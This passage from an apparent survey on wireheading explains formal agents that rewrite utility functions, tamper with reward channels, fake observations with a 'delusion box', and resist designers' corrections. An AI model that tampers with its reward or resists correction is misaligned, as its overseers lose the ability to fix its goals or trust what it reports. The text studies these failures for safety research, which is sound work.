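Machine B, the chess player whose utility function counts the games it actually wins, gains nothing by overwriting its counter. But a machine that can overwrite a counter can probably overwrite its utility function too, and a function that gives every outcome the maximum value is much easier to satisfy than one that counts chess wins. Eurisko made a similar change on its "no errors" nights. Anyone who preferred utility functions to reward signals had to explain why a more capable machine would not do the same.

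### Omohundro's drives

Most of them adopted the explanation Omohundro gave in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies for a system to clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function, and protect that function from change.

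The argument starts from self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself. The effects of a mistake also persist, so if a rewrite subtly alters the goal, the system will spend the rest of its existence working toward something that has no value under its present goal. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything.

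In his 2008 talk, Omohundro called it hopeless to stop AI systems from improving themselves. He argued that if designers blocked a system's access to its machine code, or gave it a revulsion to editing that code, the system would treat the restriction as a problem to solve. It could build a separate agent to run the modified computation, or add an interpreter on top of its own code and make the changes there.

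A system's programmers may have left its goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. If the system expects its successors to make further rewrites, it has reason to state the goal explicitly so that those rewrites serve it. It must also make trade-offs between goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and a utility function lets it do so consistently. Omohundro observed that markets and natural selection eliminate only the inconsistencies that some rival is already exploiting, but a system that inspects its own design can look for all of them in advance.

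This step is weaker than the others. A system can behave consistently without storing a utility function, and an inconsistent system has no single function to judge its own repairs by. The traveller driving in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago could become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, and the circular preferences give no reason to choose one reversal over another. So the argument explains why a system would protect a utility function it already has, but not which function it would end up with.

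Finally, an agent has strong reason to guard its utility function against change, because a changed agent could work against everything it had valued. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion.

Omohundro applied this to the chess machine in a passage of his paper that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Like machine B, the chess machine has a model of the world that includes itself. To evaluate a plan to raise its counter, it models a variant of itself that does so. That variant spends its time on the counter and wins fewer games, so the plan scores worse than playing chess. Omohundro concluded that the machine would work hard to prevent such a change.

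He added the condition that the machine's model must represent "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. If the model represents a win as an increase in the counter, raising the counter scores very well, and the machine behaves like machine A.

### Three exceptions

Omohundro claimed only that almost all systems would protect their utility functions. He gave three exceptions in the talk, all of which arise because the function is physically stored in the world.

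One exception is a utility function that refers to itself. Suppose a system's utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The system would maximize its utility by overwriting the function with zero. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to want such a system.

If the utility function takes up a lot of memory, the system might also delete parts it never expects to use, such as the value of checkers in a machine that will only ever play chess. He considered this unlikely as well.

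He found the remaining case more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it. Suppose an attack would lower the agent's utility by 50 and raise the attacker's by 20, while retaliation would lower the agent's by another 10 and the attacker's by 40. Once the attack has happened, retaliation only adds to the agent's losses, so an attacker who knows the agent's utility function will expect no retaliation and attack. If the agent adds a term that values retribution and shows the attacker the new function, the attacker now expects to lose 20 overall and stays away. The agent is better off by the standard of its original function, because the change prevents a loss of 50.

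Omohundro grouped this with the "odd cases", but it could be common. Any agent that deals with others who can inspect its utility function has a similar reason to change it, to make its promises or threats credible. If deterrence fails, the changed agent will pursue revenge at the expense of what it originally valued.

### Judging by the current function

Dewey gave the same argument for his observation-utility maximizer, an agent that ranks futures by a fixed utility function *U* of the whole interaction history. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey called it a misunderstanding to expect such an agent to take control of *U*. The agent chooses actions by the function it has now, not by whatever function it may have later. A rewrite would affect the calculation only through what the altered agent would go on to do, and an agent that no longer cared about *U* would probably do badly by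 it. Dewey reasoned in the same way that the agent would not falsify its memories to fool its future self. (He also argued that it would not tamper with its sensors, which is a harder case.)

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, an example Yampolskiy also quotes. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want to kill people and can predict that taking it would make him more likely to do so. Yudkowsky drew from this a "folk theorem" that rational agents, under ordinary circumstances, modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions. The phrase "under ordinary circumstances" allows for exceptions such as Shulman's case.

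Gandhi refuses the pill because of the deaths it would lead to, so the argument doesn't require him to have any special attachment to his own preferences. If a pill changed how his brain stored its values but left his conduct the same, he would have no reason to refuse it. The essayist Tomasik (2014) suggested that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it scores an action with the function it had before the action or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later function can cheat by rewriting it, which is harder to do if the agent uses the earlier one.

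### Hibbard's proof

In 2012 Hibbard turned this reasoning into a short proof. His agent follows a policy π, a rule that takes the history *h* and returns both an action *a′* and the policy *π′* to use from then on. Changing its utility function is one way in which an agent could change its policy. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

Here *u*(*h*) is the utility of the history so far, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future by a constant factor per step. The last term averages over what the agent might observe after taking *a′*. Hibbard defines the agent π\* as the policy that always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. In Proposition 4, he states that π\* always picks itself as the next policy.

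The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π\* would do strictly better by handing over to a different policy. Then the other policy must be worth strictly more than π\* after some next observation. But at that point π\* chooses the best of all available pairs of action and next policy, including any pair the other policy could choose, so the other policy cannot be worth more.

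Hibbard assumed a constant discount factor, which keeps an agent's preference between two future rewards the same as time passes. Suppose instead that an agent divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*, roughly as people do. If it is offered 10 points in ten steps or 15 in eleven, it prefers to wait for the 15, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. Ten steps later, it would take the 10 points at once, because 15/2 is less than 10. The earlier agent can foresee this change and has reason to rewrite its later self.

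He also assumed that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. This excludes Shulman's case, where the opponent has to see the agent's preferences. It also excludes the "Simpleton Gambit" that Orseau and Ring studied in 2011, where the environment offers the agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton.

The last assumption is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard asked why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. The argument turned out to depend heavily on this seemingly harmless assumption.

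Proposition 4 holds for any utility function, as Hibbard notes, so it covers a reinforcement learner whose utility is its latest reward. Such an agent would keep that function and could still use Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since faking its reward does not require changing what it maximizes. The proof concerns a goal's stability and applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Hibbard also cautions that an agent may make a mistake or be unable to stop other agents from corrupting it.

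### The 99 per cent objection

By 2013 Yampolskiy could report a consensus that agents able to predict the consequences of self-modification would avoid wireheading. He disagreed, arguing that no agent can predict perfectly in a chaotic universe. Even a superintelligent machine that could analyse changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, which would be superhuman, would "go astray as soon as it is turned on", because it makes trillions of decisions per second. He made the same objection to the Gandhi example, which assumes that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. Anyone who found a real pill would have to work out its effects, and a perfect analysis is next to impossible.

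The arithmetic exaggerates the problem. Very few of those trillions of decisions would be about rewriting the utility function. The agent can always leave the function alone, and it does not need to analyse a pill that it has no reason to take. A wrong analysis does damage only if it leads the agent to approve a harmful change, and before approving any change the agent could repeat the analysis, test the change on a copy, or require a large expected benefit.

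Even an agent that tries to preserve its goal risks corrupting it each time it rewrites itself. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the risk per rewrite has to be about one in 100,000. The risk is greater if the agent compares many possible rewrites and adopts the one that looks best, because it will tend to choose rewrites that it has overrated.

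Yampolskiy has not shown that an advanced machine would lose its goal immediately, but he is right that a machine motivated to preserve its goal could still fail to do so. His argument also concerns accidents, and a botched rewrite could leave the machine with almost any goal. He gives no reason to think an easily satisfied one is especially likely.

He also objected that an agent might wirehead deliberately. If it fully understood its own design, it might realize that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and might then swap its goal for an easier one. This objection fails for machine B, whose function assigns value to chess wins and none to fulfilling some other goal. It would apply to an agent built to get high values from whatever function it holds at the time.

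### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how its designers defined the value of a future.

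A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges by its current function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also judges by its current function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose the agent has ten games left, would win six of them, and would win none after the change because it would no longer care which moves it made. For simplicity, count one point per game and ignore discounting:

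| Agent | Function used to judge the future | Policy assumed to act in the future | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to replace its utility function, because a function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible value. They write that in the worst case the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, though it might also not care whether anyone shut it down.

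An agent that doesn't know its future actions depend on its utility function is indifferent to changing that function, so it might change it for no reason. It could also damage its own circuits, because it expects to carry on as before. The theoretical agent AIXI could drop an anvil on its own head for the same reason.

Only the realistic agent has reason to leave its utility function alone. The 2016 theorem shows that if its initial policy is optimal by its own standard, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, not that every optimal policy is safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement also holds for ignorant agents. His rule that ties go to the existing policy would keep an ignorant agent from changing itself, but only because the rule stipulates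 it. The 2016 theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

Writers on LessWrong had worked out much of this in 2012. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compared three agents. The first judges by its current function and assumes that it will keep it. The second adds up the utility it will experience under each later function. The third judges everything by its final function. Heinisch thought the second was the most promising, although she accepted that it would sometimes take the Simpleton Gambit. A commenter proposed a fourth, essentially the realistic agent, which judges by its current function but foresees that its later self may act on a different one.

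Another comment on Heinisch's post gave an example in which the designs behave differently when the change comes from outside the agent. An agent chooses A or B twice. Its utility function gives 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB, but before the second choice a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent starts with A, expecting to choose A again. After the swap it chooses B instead, and AB is worth −1 by the original function. A realistic agent foresees the swap and starts with B, because its altered self will then choose B again, and BB is worth 1. A hedonistic agent starts with A, because the new function will give 10 to AB.

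Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original function, since value for these agents is already defined by that function. But the theorem does identify the conditions Omohundro's argument depends on: the agent must foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its current function. An agent could have that foresight because it is intelligent, but whether it judges by its current function depends on how it was designed. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the agent would alter the chessboard program so that it reported wins.

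### Agents that choose imperfectly

The 2016 theorem assumes that the agent always takes the best action and knows exactly what each self-modification does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but let the agent make errors. In one version, its initial choice can fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected value. By step *t*, the expected loss of future value, measured from that step, can be as large as

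$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could obtain. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that maximum is 10, and the agent could lose all of it by step 67. Because the agent discounts the future, a total loss at step 67 lowers the value it calculates at the start by less than 0.01, so an agent with that tolerance might install a successor that fails completely at that step. With γ at 0.99, the same deterioration could take about 918 steps.

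An agent with slightly wrong beliefs, or a slightly wrong utility function, can lose value, but these errors do not grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly by what it believes and values, the ability to modify itself does not increase the worst-case loss. With an error of up to 0.01 per step in the utility function and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, however long the agent runs.

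This supports part of Yampolskiy's objection. He stressed that a chaotic world is hard to predict, but in this model mistakes about the outside world are errors of knowledge, which do not accumulate through self-modification. Errors of choice can accumulate, and they include misjudging how well a rewritten version of oneself will choose, which is the kind of judgement his 99 per cent figure was about. The bounds describe the worst case, though, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. The bounds also do not account for people who might notice the deterioration and correct it.

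### Resistance to correction

If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, they would have trouble correcting the mistake even if they noticed it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent would resist their attempts to change the function, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. This is a serious drawback, because the designers' problem was that they could not write down the right function in the first place.

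The same motive can interfere with learning. If designers plan to improve the agent's function as it gathers experience, the agent may have reason to stop itself from learning, because that would serve its initial function better. Designers also sometimes make an agent try actions that look inferior, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false model of the world. Those trials usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent might remove the part of its program that makes it explore.

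## Is the difference between reward and utility real?

A chess machine that judges its future by its present utility function has no reason to rewrite that function. In spring 2011, several critics who read a draft of Dewey's paper doubted that such a machine differs from a reward maximizer. The draft called its utility-based agents "O-maximizers", short for observation-utility maximizers. Tim Tyler recommended it to an online discussion group on 25 April, in a thread titled *Learning What to Value*, and Curt Welch attacked it there the same day. Hibbard had raised his own objection on a mailing list by the end of the month. Dewey answered Hibbard and Welch in a separate online discussion.

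The draft gives utilities to "outcomes", the overall effects of everything the agent does. An agent sees only its interaction history, so it has to weigh each outcome ω by how probable the history makes it. The expected utility of a complete history is then

$$\sum_{\omega} U(\omega)\, P(\omega \mid h_{1:m})$$

and an O-maximizer takes the action that makes this quantity highest on average.

### Hibbard's final reward

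Hibbard objected that anyone can turn an O-maximizer into a reward maximizer. A second agent could receive a reward of 0 in every cycle except the last, when its reward equals the sum above. Its total reward is then the O-maximizer's expected utility, so the two agents make the same choices. If the chess machine's record of ten games makes six wins 90 per cent likely and five wins 10 per cent likely, the final reward is 5.9. Hibbard asked whether the draft's case against reward maximizers would then also apply to O-maximizers.

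Dewey replied that the construction was incorrect. In reinforcement learning, rewards come from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so a designer cannot define the reward as a formula and still call the result a reward maximizer.

Hibbard's algebra is still sound. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a similar step for agents that cannot see whether their goals are met, such as Alice in Dominica, who donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria and usually does not see the result. Replacing the unseen reward with the agent's own estimate of it leaves expected utility unchanged. But the algebra does not cover how the reward reaches the agent.

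Suppose a computer next to the chess machine calculates the final reward and sends it down a wire. If the machine plays its ten games, the wire carries 5.9. If it spends the time splicing the wire, the wire carries 999, but the formula, applied to a history without any wins, gives 0. An agent that maximizes the value on the wire will therefore splice it, while one that maximizes the formula will play chess and doesn't need the wire. Hibbard's two agents make the same choices only if the wire carries the formula's value in every future they could bring about, and Dewey's argument was that a capable machine could make the two values differ.

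### What a sum of rewards can express

Translating rewards into a utility function is easier than the reverse, because a reward maximizer is already a utility maximizer. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses the discounted sum of the agent's rewards as the utility function.

Whether every goal can be written as a sum of rewards depends on what can determine each reward. In the earlier example, an agent chooses A or B twice, and AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. If each choice earned a separate reward, the values of AA and BB would have to add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, but the totals are 11 and −1. A single reward at the end that depends on both choices, like Hibbard's, fits the goal exactly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify every condition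 that a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. Wyeth and Hutter note that such results typically assume that the future depends only on the current state, which does not suit an agent that has to learn from its whole history.

In December 2025 they extended AIXI itself to any continuous utility function over histories, with the usual sum of rewards as a special case. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough stretch of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent receives 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action in cycle *t*. Waiting one more cycle always increases the amount it receives, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

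A designer who stops using reward sums must also decide what an interrupted history is worth. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, which can be read as the possibility that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by one half in the first cycle, one quarter in the second, and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an interrupted history is worth only the rewards already received, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance and assuming the worst continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1 per cycle, so always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better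 choice.

Part of their motive is alignment. They say that pursuing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power whatever form of reward its makers chose, which is a reason to want agents whose goals a user can specify. Their theorems establish which agents one can define and how close those agents' values are to being computable, but not how any of the agents would treat a reward channel.

### Every agent is an O-maximizer

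A short proof in Dewey's draft rules out any general claim that O-maximizers behave well. Let *A* be any agent whose history determines its next action. Build an O-maximizer whose utility is 1 if every action in its history is the one *A* would have taken, and 0 otherwise. This O-maximizer gets the highest utility by acting exactly as *A* does. The set of O-maximizers is therefore the set of all such agents.

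That set includes Dewey's own AI-RL, which tapes down the supervisor's button and leaves the tomato beds empty. An O-maximizer that copies AI-RL would do the same. Dewey saw this and wrote in the draft that he could not show any characteristic behaviour for O-maximizers, though he had shown one for reward maximizers in his appendix. Tyler quoted this passage to the group on 26 April and took the draft's position to be that O-maximizers do not *necessarily* behave like reward maximizers, and that if any agent can avoid wireheading, an O-maximizer can.

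In a later online exchange, one critic complained that the constructed agent does not really choose by utility. It works out what *A* would do, labels that action with a 1 and performs it, so the label has no effect on the choice. A defender answered that the agent does assign a utility to each action and pick the highest, which is all the definition requires. Both were right, but the critic's point matters more to a designer, who would need a well-behaved *A* before writing the function that copies it. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the proof shows how to describe an agent's behaviour but does not help a designer find good behaviour.

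Welch argued that reward maximizers are just as flexible. If the designer gives AIXI a reward of 1 whenever its action matches *A*'s and 0 whenever it doesn't, AIXI will come to act like *A*. Tyler at first disagreed, imagining a machine that had earned 3 each time it took action E and 1 each time it took action D. A utility function could still rank D higher, while a reward maximizer would most likely choose E. Welch replied that a designer who wanted D would not have rewarded E so highly.

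On 29 April Tyler changed his mind. He now thought that one could in theory train a reinforcement learner to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to given inputs, if one could program its brain and reward function and give it fake memories from before it was "born". He explained elsewhere that the memories would spell out what to do after every possible set of observations up to some length. This would take a lot of memories, since even with only three possible inputs per cycle, there are about 3.5 billion different sequences of 20 inputs.

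The main difficulty is enforcement, not size. Suppose *A* is well behaved and never touches the reward channel. Under Welch's scheme, a machine that seizes the channel has departed from *A* and should receive 0, but once it controls the channel, nobody can enforce the 0. False memories of having received 0 for such attempts might deter it, but only while it believes them. An O-maximizer built to copy *A* needs no deception, because a history in which it departs from *A* has a utility of 0 whatever numbers arrive afterwards. The two kinds of agent can be made to behave alike while the channel is secure, but critics of reinforcement learning did not expect it to stay secure.

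### Welch's two machines

Welch also objected that an O-maximizer, though defined mathematically, would have to be built with one part that calculates expected value and another that picks actions to maximize it. He regarded these as two machines, with the calculator acting as the rewarder. He argued that it makes no difference whether an engineer counts the calculator as part of the agent or part of the environment, because the agent can modify it either way. A sufficiently intelligent agent would realize this, so wireheading would always be "on the table".

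Dewey granted that the agent might be able to alter its utility function, but asked what would motivate it to do so, since it judges futures by its present function. He stressed that an O-maximizer does not try to bring about futures in which it *will assign* high utility, whereas a reward maximizer's choices do depend on what its rewarder will do later.

"Picking actions to maximize the output of the calculator" can describe either agent. Suppose the chess machine considers rewiring the calculator to output 999. If it feeds a description of the predicted future into the calculator as it is now, the plan scores 0. If it instead predicts what the calculator will display after the rewiring, the plan scores 999. The machine's parts and the formula stored in the calculator are the same in both cases, but only a machine that aims at the later display has the motive Welch described.

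Dewey's answer works for a machine that plans in this way, but Welch doubted that practical machines would plan at all. His example was TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing. As Welch described it, a neural network estimates the chance of winning from any position, and after each game the program moves its estimates for the positions in that game towards 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. After millions of games the estimates are good enough to guide its moves. If engineers used a similar method to train the part of an O-maximizer that picks actions, strengthening whatever tended to come before a high output from the calculator, that output would be a reward signal. Putting the calculator inside the agent is therefore not enough, and Welch was right to distrust a proposal that did not specify how the parts would work together.

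Tyler's view lay between theirs. He saw some advantage in building the evaluator into the agent, because the designer could specify the goal directly instead of leaving the agent to infer it from rewards. But he expected systems like Dewey's to be quite likely to wirehead unless their makers took special care. Welch suggested one precaution, entangling the reward value so thoroughly with the rest of the machine that any attempt to separate it would destroy the machine before it could collect the reward. He could think of many ways to reduce the problem but did not know how to eliminate it.

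Dewey told Tyler that his own account of wireheading was clearly unconvincing and needed work. By then the conference had accepted the paper, and he had to cut four pages. After presenting it in August, he reported that most of his listeners had understood the basic argument against powerful reinforcement learners. Some were unmoved because their own systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness, instead of one. But an agent that judges plans by the signals it will receive gains from capturing any of them, though several may be harder to capture than one.

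### Planning with the current reward function

If the difference is whether an agent judges its plans by its current function or by a future signal, designers should be able to build a reinforcement learner that uses its current function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse such a design in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, later published in *Synthese*). They trace it to Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter reward tampering when he designed the self-rewriting Gödel machine. In 2007 he proposed that the agent evaluate simulated futures with the reward function it has when planning. Everitt and colleagues credit Dewey, among others, with discussing the same method.

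They assume that a program, the implemented reward function, converts the state of the world into a reward, and that the agent's actions may change the program. Let $R(S_t; \Theta)$ be the reward for state $S_t$ when the program has settings Θ. At time *k*, a standard reinforcement learner maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

while an agent that plans with its current reward function maximizes the expected value of

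$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The formulas differ in one subscript. The standard learner scores each future state by the settings in force at that time, so it can gain by changing them. The other agent scores every future state by today's settings, which no later action can alter.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area times one setting, plus the number of rocks there times another. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself.

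Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, the initial settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the agent can move everything it wants to the goal. Once it has finished, the rewards per step are:

| Design | Behaviour | Reward the agent observes | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Flips the diamond setting to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
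| Current function, foresees later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Accepts the user's correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that plans with its current function and foresees later changes is the realistic agent of the 2016 paper on self-modification. Because it resists correction, it does even worse by the designers' standard than the tampering learner. The agent in the last row corresponds to that paper's ignorant agent. It is indifferent to changes, which is useful here because it does not dodge the user. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may act inconsistently, pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out again.

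These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues think would be easy to miss. The reward function must not affect the world directly, which excludes cases like Shulman's, where others can read it. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on what the settings will later be. For the agent that foresees changes, the settings must also carry no information about how the world works, because otherwise the agent might alter them to learn something from the user's reaction. Planning with the current function also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information about the world, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate kind of tampering.

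The design also requires a model that predicts possible futures and a reward function that the agent can apply to those predictions, which many reinforcement learners lack. Everitt and Hutter contrast agents that plan with an explicit model, such as AIXI, with "model-free" agents such as DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. A model-free agent only learns estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and some of the safeguards Everitt and Hutter propose do not work without an explicit model. A supervisor with a button doesn't provide a reward function that the machine can apply to predictions, because the machine cannot use the button to find out what he would think of a greenhouse it has not yet planted. It would have to predict his judgement, and its designers would have to make sure that it was predicting what he would approve of and not merely when he would press the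 button.

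## Could an agent with a utility function still deceive its own senses?

A chess machine that never rewrites its utility function can still give that function false information. If the function counts wins shown on a screen and the machine can make the screen show a win, a fake win will score as highly as a real one.

### A goal written in observations

Ring and Orseau examined this case with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Besides the reinforcement learner, they considered a goal-seeking agent, which has an explicit utility function and receives no reward. Its utility is 1 in the cycle when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 in every other cycle. Each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching the goal.

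The function reads only the agent's observations and ignores its actions:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Two histories with the same observations therefore have the same utility, even if the agent checkmated its opponent in one and programmed the box to display a checkmate in the other.

In Statement 2, Ring and Orseau claim that this agent will use the box too. Let *n* be the length of the shortest run of observations that satisfies the goal, *l* the number of cycles the agent would need to reach the goal by ordinary means, and *P* the probability it assigns to the box existing. Then

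$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P \cdot 2^{-n}, \qquad v_{\text{no}} \le 2^{-l}$$

and programming the box is certainly the better plan once

$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If the box could show a checkmate in the next cycle and reaching one in a real game would take eight cycles, the agent would use the box once *P* exceeded 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.8 per cent. The corresponding threshold for the reinforcement learner was never below 50 per cent.

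Much of the difference comes from the steep discount. If each cycle of delay reduced the value by 1 per cent instead of half, the threshold would be about 93 per cent. But the calculation also assumes that honest play always succeeds. If the agent expected to win only six games in ten, the threshold would drop from 93 to about 56 per cent. So even a patient agent can have reason to fake its goal, because faking it can be more certain than winning.

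### Seeking predictions and seeking knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by correctly predicting its next input, also uses the box (Statement 3). The argument relies on a result about Solomonoff's prediction method. If the program that describes the true world starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the predictor makes roughly *n* errors before it settles on that program, since each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

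Suppose the true program has a weight of 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, while all programs that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−30</sup>. These figures are illustrative, but the combined weight must be larger because it includes the true program. The agent then needs only about 30 errors to become convinced that it has a box, compared with about 10,000 to learn how its world works. Once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent sets the box to output something predictable and stops learning about the world.

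Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite aim. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the combined starting weight of all the programs that fit its history. Every surprising observation eliminates some of those programs, and the agent acts to minimize the weight of those that remain at some distant future time. If it uses the box, it sees only the output of a program it wrote, which gives it no information about the outside world. With the figures above, the remaining weight could never fall below 2<sup>−30</sup>, whereas the agent could bring it down towards 2<sup>−10,000</sup> by observing the real world.

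Ring and Orseau accordingly state in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box, although it might still try the box to find out what it does. The statement covers only the version of the agent that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

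Randomness weakens this result. Each toss of a fair coin halves ρ(*h*), so an agent that minimizes ρ(*h*) could keep watching coin tosses indefinitely. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this agent as "entropy-seeking" and notes that noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in. If the delusion box could generate random output, the agent would have a reason to use it. In 2013 Orseau and colleagues introduced an "information-seeking" agent, which values the expected change in its beliefs about which environment is the true one. This agent places no value on watching a coin it already knows is fair. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions coincide when every environment under consideration is deterministic.

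A larger drawback is that people usually want machines to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking agent in a greenhouse would grow tomatoes only if growing them gave it information. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objected that the agent's utility function is too specialized and that the agent would be prone to harmful side effects, among which he includes taking resources from people. He did suggest using the utility function for a limited training period, so that an agent could learn about its world before starting its real task.

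### Dewey on altered sensors

The observation-utility maximizer in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* ranks whole histories, including its own actions, so it can take account of what it has done to its sensors. Dewey argued that a properly designed utility function allows for how reliable the sensors are, so that a favourable reading from a sensor the agent has tampered with does not count as evidence of a favourable outcome.

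Suppose a chess game has just ended and the machine, which has not yet seen the result, thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of having won. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so its expected utility is 0.6 if it leaves an accurate display alone. If it rigs the display to show a win whatever happened, a utility function that counts displayed wins gives 1. A function that takes the rigging into account still gives 0.6, because the rigged display carries no information about the result. With this second function, rigging the display after the game doesn't change the machine's expected utility. Rigging it during a game would lower expected utility, because the machine needs to see the board to choose good moves.

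The argument depends heavily on the function being "properly designed". A designer could try to list the actions that corrupt a sensor and give a low value to any history that contains them. But a robot's actions are limb movements, and some sequences of ordinary movements end with a hand over the camera. Everitt and Hutter (2016) write in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that it is typically very hard to predict which sequences will subvert the agent's sensory data. If the list left out one workable method, the agent could use that method to fake a success that its function would count as real.

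Letting the utility function draw on the agent's beliefs is more promising. The formula in Dewey's draft does this by weighting each outcome by its probability given the agent's history. An agent that understands what it did to its display will not believe the display, and a more intelligent agent should be harder to fool. But the designer then has to define the outcomes. The programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses about the world have no part labeled "chessboard", and Dewey's formula does not specify how to find the part of the agent's model that represents the board.

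### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard tried to fill this gap with model-based utility functions. He started from how he thought about his own dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged them to be reasonably happy. He based this on a mental model of the house built from past observations, not on anything he was seeing at the time. A film of happy dogs would not have changed his judgement, because he knew that films are make-believe.

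His agent first looks for the single program *q* that best explains its history *h*:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) measures how well the program fits the history, and ρ(*q*) gives more weight to shorter programs. A program's outputs may be random. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at each step gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128.

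The agent then calculates utility from the internal states of that program. It usually can't be sure which states the program has passed through, so it averages over the possible sequences of states *z*:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

This average has the same form as Dewey's, but Hibbard adds that the outcomes are states of a model the agent learns. The designer cannot refer to those states directly, since the model does not exist when the agent is built. Instead, the designer provides a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and the agent looks for something in the finished model that matches it.

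### The hidden variable

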